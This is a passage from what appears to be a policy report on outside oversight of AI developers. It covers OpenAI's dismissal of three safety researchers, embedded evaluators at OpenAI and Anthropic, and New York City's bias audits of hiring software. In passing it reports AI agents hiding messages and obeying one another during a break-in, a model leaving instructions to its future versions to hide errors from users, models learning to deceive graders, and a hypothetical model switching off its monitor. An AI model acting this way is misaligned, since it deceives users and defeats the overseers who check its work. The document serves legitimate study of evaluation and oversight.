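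The investigators were only partly independent by the definition used here. They seem to have been free to reach their own conclusions, several of which were embarrassing for OpenAI, but they could not choose all their questions or publish without permission. Their findings about the agents are therefore fairly trustworthy, but the report does not clear OpenAI's managers, because it did not cover their decisions.

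### The dismissals

OpenAI employees had argued over these terms internally. The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which the Hindustan Times reprinted in late October as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI told the Journal that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, said he had warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI put him on the team that worked with METR.

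Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and his colleague Mikita Balesni led a 2025 paper on why developers should preserve the chain of thought as a way of monitoring models. Jasmine Wang, another OpenAI safety researcher, was a co-author. In the summer of 2026, Greenblatt drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs that would let a model reason at length without writing its steps down. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then shared it without disclosing company secrets.

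On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report confused. Within weeks, the company began looking for the source of the leak. Later that month its security staff asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with an outside researcher. Balesni says the staff named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

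About a week after the phone checks, OpenAI dismissed all three at simultaneous meetings. Statements from 8 and 9 October date the dismissals to the previous week but do not give the day. In its first public explanation, quoted by thezvi, OpenAI said that three people, whom it did not name, had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures".

On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to host outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with those elsewhere. They also gave their own accounts of the dismissals.

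- Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reprinted by The Indian Express (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.
- Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that it suspected him of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. According to the letter, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported, his job included work with other companies on monitoring, and he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
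- Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She had once needed that access for work, had asked the company to remove it, and had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and said it agreed with the letter on monitoring and would keep working with outside evaluators. In a statement reported in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, it added that all three had broken its policies more than once, and not only when dealing with an evaluator. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

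### What is agreed and what nobody outside has established

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three together after an internal investigation, that Korbak's job involved working with METR, and that the use of Signal was a factor in the decision. OpenAI says that it had not approved Signal for this use, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak does not deny using Signal with Greenblatt, and calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

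OpenAI has not said publicly which information the three mishandled, or whether it reached anyone unauthorized. The three say they never received a written explanation and never shared confidential information outside the company. No outsider has established who leaked to The Information, or whether OpenAI's stated reasons for the dismissals were its real ones. These questions were still open when the Journal published its investigation in late October. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, so it did not abandon outside evaluation altogether after the dismissals.

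The timing fits both accounts. The three had become prominent critics of the industry's direction, but OpenAI was also looking for the source of a leak and would naturally begin with people who talked to outsiders. It had tolerated plenty of open criticism before then. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. However, the three say they were given different reasons, while all of them had pressed for more caution. OpenAI may have legal reasons for keeping the details private, as thezvi acknowledges, but no one can test its account without them.

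Greenblatt's two roles make the case harder to judge. OpenAI had let him into its offices as an investigator, but he was also an outside researcher campaigning about how companies should design their models. A conversation with him about the Hugging Face transcripts might have been authorised when one about the design of Astra was not. The messages that could show which conversations took place may have disappeared.

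It would help to see the instructions OpenAI gave Korbak about dealing with METR and the authorisation Balesni says he received, and to know whether other employees used Signal for work and kept their jobs. A court or regulator could examine all of this in confidence, without revealing how OpenAI's models work.

### Why evaluators depend on employees

An evaluator can only ask for records it knows about. On their first two visits, the Hugging Face investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. They asked OpenAI's researchers how they had chosen the set, and noted in a draft that it was incomplete. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The new set overlapped with the first, but it let the investigators estimate how much of the agents' activity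 they were missing.

Employees also helped in smaller ways. One worked with the investigators to check nearly 19 million other files for hidden messages. Another mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they obeyed each other so readily. The agreement did not let METR pursue that lead, but future investigators will know to ask about it.

The dismissals could discourage this kind of help even if OpenAI was right. An employee who answers an evaluator's question gains little personally and now has reason to fear being fired if the answer turns out to break the rules. If the rules are unclear, the safe choice is to say less than they allow. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outside groups or to raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. But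 the fear would be reasonable, since most employees know no more than the public does about what the three did.

If the researchers are right, the damage is worse, because employees would learn that helping an evaluator too well can end their careers. Under either account, OpenAI could reduce the fear by doing what the letter asked and stating clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would also protect its secrets, because an employee who broke them could no longer claim to have misunderstood.

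### Protection for staff who talk to a private evaluator

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, already barred the company from retaliating against anyone who in good faith reported misconduct or a concern about AI safety. Under the policy, employees can report to a manager, the compliance team or an anonymous reporting line. They can also go to an "outside authority" without telling OpenAI first.

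The outside authorities are all public bodies, such as regulators, law enforcement agencies, Congress and California's attorney general. The policy does not mention private evaluators such as METR. Its examples of misconduct include unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels. The policy therefore protects an employee who takes a safety concern to the attorney general, but may treat sending the same concern to METR over Signal as misconduct. When it announced the policy, OpenAI (2026) added that staff still may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

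The policy does forbid retaliation for "participating in an investigation", and someone in Korbak's position might argue that this includes METR's inquiry. But the surrounding text is about reports made to the company and how it handles them, so OpenAI could reply that the phrase covers only its own investigations.

American law leaves much the same gap. California's law on frontier AI protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general or a federal authority. It also protects reports to a manager, or to another such employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but it does not list private evaluators among the recipients. European law goes somewhat further. According to the policy's appendix for the European Union, the law there may protect disclosures to the media or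 civil society organisations, but only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the public is in imminent danger.

The reason for a dismissal can therefore decide whether an employee has any protection. Korbak says he raised his worries about monitoring inside OpenAI, and Balesni says he discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. Dismissing them for that would have broken OpenAI's own policy, and perhaps the law if the concerns were serious enough. The policy and the law would give them little protection if they were dismissed for how they spoke to METR or Greenblatt. OpenAI denies the first reason and has partly confirmed the second, so even a complete account of what happened might not help the researchers much.

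Former employees had asked for stronger protection well before this. Saunders (2024), who had resigned from OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that insiders needed a clear point of contact and legal protection if the public wanted to hear from them. He also called for outside testing before and after release.

A rule that protected everything employees tell a private evaluator could let secrets reach a rival developer that uses the same evaluator. A narrower rule would avoid most of that danger. It could protect employees who answer questions within an agreed inquiry, or who report a safety concern to an evaluator that the company has let in and bound to confidentiality. It would not protect employees who gave the same material to a journalist or a competitor.

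## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works inside a company, with access to some of its internal systems and staff. METR and Redwood Research tried this arrangement at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to bring in embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company's evaluators would get much the same access as its employees.

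### What Amodei and Altman promised

Dario Amodei made his promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models. According to CNBC, he wrote it after researchers left Anthropic and warned about the existential threats AI poses. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

Anthropic's pledge on evaluators did not depend on what its rivals did, unlike its position on slowing down. But evaluators inside both companies could make a joint slowdown easier by confirming to each company that the other had slowed down.

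NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Altman's phrase "employee-like access". Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) summarises Amodei's pledge as "employee-level access". The difference hardly matters, because both phrases leave unclear which employee's access evaluators would get. At OpenAI, a new sales recruit and the head of research see very different things.

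METR suggested a more exact test in October, writing that evaluators studying unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes the passage and adds that METR wanted this to include training code and the company's simulation tools. By that test, an outsider studying deception would see what OpenAI's own deception researchers see, but would not be entitled to the company's sales records.

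### Why Apollo Research wants to see training and internal use

Evaluators who get only a finished model can miss dangers that arose during training. Suppose a model is rewarded whenever an automated grader accepts its work, and it sometimes gets work accepted by hiding an error. It may learn to hide errors in general. If the developer then trains it to stop, the finished model may have become honest or just better at choosing when to hide things. Tests of its behaviour may not distinguish the two, but evaluators with the training records could at least see that hiding errors had once been rewarded.

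Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI found and published this itself.

Developers also use their models internally before customers can, often with access to code and computers that no customer has. An evaluation conducted at release would have missed the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

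Records of training and internal use also help evaluators assess models that recognise tests, a reason Apollo Research (2026) gives for deeper access. Evaluators can read what the model did during ordinary work at the company, so they don't have to rely on its behaviour in a test.

Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could learn. But it argues that detecting scheming takes skills that building models does not, and that one evaluator can develop those skills and use them at several companies. An outsider can also read secret records and publish only the conclusion, which makes the developer's claims more credible without revealing the records to rivals. Apollo adds that sharing expertise this way works only if many developers take part.

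### Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty

In September, Anthropic announced that it would embed staff from Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Their job is to test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models will behave in line with human values.

An evaluator can test safeguards by trying to get past a filter and counting the successes. Judging whether a model will act in line with human values is much vaguer, and two competent evaluators could disagree about what counts as a pass, so readers would need to know what Faculty's staff saw and how they reached their judgement. In a post quoted by CNBC, Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. It is unknown how long Faculty's staff will stay, whom they may talk to, and whether Anthropic can edit their findings.

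Anthropic pays Accenture directly, citing "the importance and urgency of this work", but said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Direct payment is a reasonable stopgap, but Anthropic both chose the evaluator and pays it. The two companies also announced a partnership in December 2025 to help large businesses adopt Claude, so a harsh report could put more than Faculty's fee at risk. But Accenture is big enough to survive losing a client, which a small evaluator might not be.

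Anthropic also said it was talking to METR and other nonprofits that plan to use their own money to try out "elements" of embedded evaluation. That would remove the fee, but the nonprofits would still depend on Anthropic for access. METR can probably afford this, since in August it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Staffing may be a tighter limit than money, because METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and has also agreed to work at OpenAI.

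METR has already published a report on Anthropic, dated 5 November, that examined how much AI was speeding up the company's development of new models. According to NPR, the report raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, the day California sued it. The lawsuit probably did not prompt them, because OpenAI had said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts. OpenAI said the work would support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that technology companies had signed in September.

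Each group's access depends on its task. The access OpenAI lists includes model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems, and discussions with the responsible researchers and engineers. Mowshowitz considers all four groups credible choices, but their tasks and terms differ a good deal.

**Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months. That comes to roughly 500 working days, compared with 18 for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Apollo will look for subversion, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions, and will assess four claims:

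1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Models do not attempt subversion even when evaluators try hard to provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

A clean record of internal use means little unless OpenAI could have detected an attempt, so Apollo can't say much about internal use until it has assessed detection. These claims are also easier to refute than to confirm. A single transcript of a model sabotaging its monitor would refute the claim about internal use, but to confirm it, Apollo would need records covering most of what OpenAI's models have done inside the company.

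According to UA.News, Apollo will be able to read relevant code, data and reinforcement learning results, including rewards and any available reasoning. It will also be able to query model checkpoints, for example to find out when an unwanted behaviour appeared. Its access is limited to agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

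Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo's staff work on OpenAI's computers and must keep a record of formal conversations, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

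METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. It can sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run. Within those limits, METR chooses what to investigate and which experiments to try, whereas the agreement for the Hugging Face inquiry fixed its questions. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a separate METR test of its monitoring but, as Mother Jones points out, acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October.

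**Transluce**, a research lab, will look for gaps and possible improvements in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs during post-training, the stage that shapes how a model responds to people. OpenAI must approve in advance which models and documents Transluce can see and which researchers it can talk to.

**Goodfire** specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its researchers will use their own software to monitor training runs and help OpenAI fix unwanted behaviour. OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he is right that it is closer to engineering help than to an independent check, though it may still make the models safer. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for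 over $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. If the report is accurate, Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI may be a potential buyer of the company examining it.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire | Faculty (at Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Look for subversion and test whether OpenAI could detect it | Look for misbehaviour in one large training run; test monitoring | Find gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitor and debug training runs | Test safeguards; assess models' behaviour against human values |
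| Duration | Four months | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Staff contact | Authorised employees | Unknown | Approved researchers | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; other terms unknown | Unknown |
| Payment | Unknown | Unknown, but METR's policy is to take none for independent assessments | Unknown | Unknown | Paid by Anthropic |
| Publication | Two reports | OpenAI says it can publish findings | OpenAI says it can publish findings | Some findings as work proceeds | Unknown |
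| Redaction | OpenAI can ask for cuts to confidential material; Apollo can explain their effect | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The unknown payments matter because OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, and only some decline.

### What Apollo can publish

Apollo plans one report on what training encouraged and another on the remaining three claims. Both will cover Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess.

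OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. In its announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo says it can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. If Apollo found that training had rewarded a model for misleading an automated grader, for example, OpenAI might ask it to cut the transcripts and the description of the task. Readers would see the conclusion and a note that its evidence was missing, and would have to decide how far to trust Apollo.

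This is close to what Apollo says outside evaluators are for, but it makes Apollo's independence more important, because readers can't check the evidence themselves. The two sides could also disagree about whether a passage is a real secret or merely embarrassing. It is unclear who would settle such disagreements, and the independent mediator Brundage and colleagues proposed would be useful.

Apollo's terms are still better than those of the earlier pilot, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed, so readers couldn't tell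 whether something important was missing.

A stricter rule applies to what Apollo learns by talking to OpenAI employees. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI confirms it in an official statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

This rule is reasonable because employees make mistakes, and an engineer who heard about an incident from a colleague may get the details wrong. An attestation also commits OpenAI, which could not later dismiss its own official statement as one person's confusion. But the rule gives OpenAI some control over unwelcome information that nobody wrote down or that appears only in records Apollo cannot see.

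### A case in which OpenAI declines to confirm something

Suppose an authorised engineer tells Apollo that, during internal use, a model switched off a program that was monitoring it. If true, this would refute the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo asks OpenAI for an attestation, and OpenAI declines. It may have declined because the engineer was mistaken, because confirming the story might reveal how the monitor works, or because it does not want the public to know.

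Apollo then looks for its own evidence. If it has access to the logs from that session and they show the model switching off the monitor, it can publish the finding. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the log entries and the details of the monitor, but could not object to the finding merely because it was unfavourable.

If the model or the date falls outside the agreed limits, Apollo may never see the logs. Without them, it cannot publish the engineer's account or state that the event happened. It can report that OpenAI declined to provide an attestation and that Apollo therefore cannot confirm the claim about internal use.

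Apollo's announcement does not specify how detailed that statement could be. If Apollo wrote that OpenAI had declined to say whether a model switched off its monitor, it would practically be publishing the engineer's story. If it wrote only that OpenAI had declined to confirm "information about internal use", readers would know that something was missing but not whether the incident was serious or trivial.

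OpenAI has some reason not to decline. It invited Apollo in partly to reassure people, and a report in which Apollo writes "we could not confirm this" is not very reassuring. If OpenAI declined repeatedly, Apollo could report each refusal, and readers would reasonably become suspicious.

The engineer also risks being identified. By asking for an attestation, Apollo reveals that someone has told it about the incident, and the record of formal conversations may show who. Some employees may prefer to say nothing after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn, two of whom said they were dismissed over their contact with outside groups. Being on the authorised list offers some protection, because OpenAI could hardly punish an engineer just for a conversation it had approved. Someone who isn't on the list lacks that protection and cannot talk to Apollo about anything substantive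 without OpenAI finding out.

### The critics' objections and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She considers these conversations important because employees can point out what outsiders miss. Employees did this for the Hugging Face investigators. A list of employees approved by OpenAI makes this less likely, since the company may not know which of its employees has noticed a problem.

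Von Arx also objected that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This is a serious gap in assessing how the company handles danger. OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and their messages would be an obvious place to learn who knew and what they did about it. Training records show how a model behaved, but not whether a manager ignored a warning. However, the messages also contain trade secrets and private conversations, and evaluators may also work for rivals. OpenAI could reduce that risk by opening only the channels of the teams responsible for the models under review.

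Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that in some cases OpenAI also approves each member of an evaluator's team. Checking people who will handle secret code is ordinary security practice, but the power to approve team members would also let OpenAI exclude a well-qualified critic. Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI set different terms for each group. Different terms are reasonable where the groups' tasks differ, although they make the groups' reports harder to compare.

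Evaluators with generous access get more material than they can read. The Hugging Face investigators had to leave most of their reading to an AI model that made mistakes. Six people with four months can check far more by hand than three people with six days, but they can't read everything from a large training run. They will need help from OpenAI's staff, or better tools, to know where to look.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving evaluators deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to "deepen these relationships over time". The company added that evaluators could ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list.

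This is a fair defence of starting with a pilot. Good rules for Slack access, for example, would be hard to write before anyone had worked with embedded evaluators. Nothing forced OpenAI to let any of these groups in, as Mowshowitz acknowledges. But the lack of standards does not explain why the access is so narrow. METR had published a fuller proposal a month earlier, and OpenAI chose to do less. Altman had also set a standard by promising "employee-like access".

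Some of the evaluators agree that OpenAI's pilots fell short. Transluce said that its pilot did not offer employee-level or employee-like access, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo called its own pilot an ambitious first step, but said that the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. There is disagreement about whether the shortfall is temporary. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the White House Accord but not Altman's pledge, and took this as a sign that the company was retreating from the pledge. He hopes that he is wrong and that the pilot will lead to something better. OpenAI could settle the matter by setting a date for fuller access, or by saying what the evaluators have to demonstrate first.

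### The dispute between Apollo and OpenAI in December

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that OpenAI was treating the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes. Infobae reported that outside experts had told TechCrunch such a limit would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems follow their developers' aims.

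Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. Chen said the evaluators have access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo can ask for more.

Both descriptions could be accurate. OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run is still only one part of one model's training. The run is a sensible place to start, because rewards can teach a model to deceive, and Apollo might well find evidence there that refutes OpenAI's first claim. But if Apollo finds nothing, it will have learned little about other stages of training or other models, and it will need different records to assess internal use. Nightingale's researchers similarly predicted in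 a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

The dispute came early in a four-month, two-stage project, so OpenAI may yet widen Apollo's access. Because Apollo was free to describe the limits on its access, the public learned about the problem before either report came out. The terms of the summer pilot, by contrast, barred METR and Redwood from even disclosing what OpenAI had cut. But Chen's irritation shows the risk for Apollo, which needs OpenAI's cooperation for the rest of its work.

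OpenAI did not say which part of Meinke's statement was inaccurate, and neither side has publicly identified a request for access that OpenAI refused. So outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has blocked something Apollo needs or the two are still negotiating next steps. Apollo could clear this up in its first report by listing what it asked for, when it asked, and how OpenAI answered.

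## New York City's required bias audits of hiring software

New York City requires some outside audits by law, whereas Apollo Research works at OpenAI by invitation and has to negotiate over what it can see. Since July 2023 the city has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. This software is much simpler than a frontier model, and the required audit is mostly arithmetic, but researchers and a state auditor have had time to study how companies respond to the law.

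### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to give people a score, ranking or recommendation. The tool must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in screening people for a job or promotion. A program that reads applications and picks people to interview could qualify. The job must be based at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. The law does not cover software that looks for people to invite to apply, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP).

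An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool favours people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. The auditor normally works from records of the tool's real use. Employers that use the same tool can pool their records, and an auditor with too few records can use test data instead.

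The employer has to post a summary of the audit on its website with the date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, and explain what the tool will assess. The notice has to include instructions for requesting a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

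The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses a tool without a valid, published audit is a separate violation, and so is each failure to notify an applicant. But the law sets no penalty for a bad audit result. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says the law requires no particular action after an audit, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

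### The impact ratio

The main result of the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If 100 women and 100 men apply for a job and the tool advances 30 women and 50 men, the selection rates are 30% and 50%, so the impact ratio for women is 30/50, or 0.6.

American regulators and courts have often used a ratio of 0.8 as a rough threshold, known as the four-fifths rule. A lower ratio suggests that a hiring method may be discriminatory and needs a closer look. Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but sets no minimum ratio.

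A ratio of 0.6 does not show why the rates differ. The tool might be marking women down for career breaks, or the men who applied might have had more relevant experience. A ratio of 1 does not prove that a tool is fair either, because the tool could advance equal shares of men and women while rejecting the best-qualified women.

Pooling records can also hide differences between employers. Suppose two employers use the same tool, and each has 100 male and 100 female applicants. The tool advances 60 men and 40 women at the first employer, and 40 men and 60 women at the second. At each employer, the less selected sex has a ratio of 0.67. Across both, the tool advances 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women, so the pooled ratio is 1. The employers don't have to be hiring for the same kind of job.

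If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. This comparison can miss differences among the highest scorers. An employer that interviews only the highest-scoring tenth might interview no women and still report a ratio of 1 if half the women and half the men scored above the median.

Ratios for small groups are unreliable. In the city rule's example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, which gives them a ratio of 0.33. If one more of the 12 had scored above the median, the ratio would have been 0.44. Auditors can therefore leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but then the ratios don't show how the tool treats that group.

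The required audit does not cover age, disability or religion. It also includes no figures for human recruiters, so an applicant who sees a poor ratio can't tell whether a person would have been fairer.

### How many employers posted an audit

In late 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices as if they were looking for jobs. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) gave them a random sample of 391 employers from a list of those that had hired recent Cornell graduates, leading internship providers, and employers the researchers had found in an earlier search for audits. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages.

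Researchers found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Only 11 had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

The 5% audit rate may be too high for employers in general, because the list deliberately included some that had already posted an audit. But the students probably missed some documents. The researchers learned of two more audits when they wrote to the employers afterwards. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

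Audits were still scarce a year later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they knew of up to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. New York has many thousands of employers, but nobody knows how many use a tool the law covers.

### Why a missing notice does not prove a violation

Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons why a search might find nothing. They have very different legal consequences.

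| Possible reason | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It does not use a hiring tool of this kind | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if it is using the tool |
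| It sends its notices by email or post | No, but it still has to post the audit |
| It posted the documents somewhere obscure | Probably, because the city requires a clear and conspicuous place |

An outsider usually cannot tell which reason applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can confirm that some employers obeyed the law but not that the others broke it. They therefore do not claim that 95% of the employers broke the law.

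The third reason is probably common. Of the 26 employers that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may have been right, because the city's final rule interprets "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. The rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

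Suppose two employers buy identical software that scores applicants. The first bases 40% of its decision on the score, 30% on experience and 30% on a manager's opinion. The law applies because the score counts for more than any other factor. The second employer weights the three factors equally, so it needs no audit and owes applicants no notice unless it uses the score to overrule the other factors.

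Only the employer knows how much weight it gives the score, and even it may not know precisely, since seeing a low score may lower a manager's opinion of the applicant. An employer can avoid the law by changing its written hiring procedure, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge its decision that the law does not apply.

### Why an employer might keep an audit private

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer had posted a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, then removed it before the students began their search. The employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, but it did not reply when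 the researchers asked.

These facts suggest that employers tend to publish good results and withhold bad ones, though Wright and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't prove it. Employers have a clear reason to withhold bad results, because a low ratio on a company's website could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and the law doesn't protect an employer that publishes one.

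Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a ratio of 0.6 would add a 5% chance of a lawsuit costing $2 million, for an expected cost of $100,000. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for a year of violations at $547,500, assuming one violation a day. An employer that cared only about money would publish the ratio only if it thought the chance of receiving that maximum fine was above about 18%. It could also legally stop using the tool, which might be cheaper than publishing the ratio or risking the fine.

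Auditors also left out about 20% of the ratios because the groups, most of them indigenous, were too small. The rules allow this, but a tool could therefore treat Native American applicants badly for years without any published ratio showing it.

### Who hires the auditors and who supplies the data

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Some of the researchers belonged to groups that had commented on the city's draft rules, and some also worked on *Null Compliance*, so the two studies are not fully independent. The interviews are still the best account of how the audits work in practice, and several auditors admitted things that reflect badly on their own trade.

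Employers are responsible for getting an audit, but most of them lease their software from a vendor, which may hold the records the auditor needs. The law places no duty on the vendor. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get data, and called vendors' cooperation one of the biggest obstacles to complying. Others said confidentiality agreements between employers and vendors hindered them. Vendors do have real secrets and applicants' private details to protect, but an employer's auditor has no legal power to make the vendor hand over data.

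Some employers were also reluctant to share data. One auditor said clients were "frugal" with their data at first and gave full access only after early results indicated a problem. Another had clients who did not record applicants' sex or ethnicity and concluded that their tools could not be biased. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women. Some auditors guessed people's race or sex from their names, although DCWP forbids guessed data.

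The choice of records matters as much as access to them. An employer can limit an audit to certain years or regions, and DCWP asks only that the summary explain why. "We could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results," one auditor told Groves and colleagues, but said the firm would never do so. Two honest auditors could also reach different results for the same tool because, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules leave them to work out how to access it, what evidence to collect and how to interpret that evidence.

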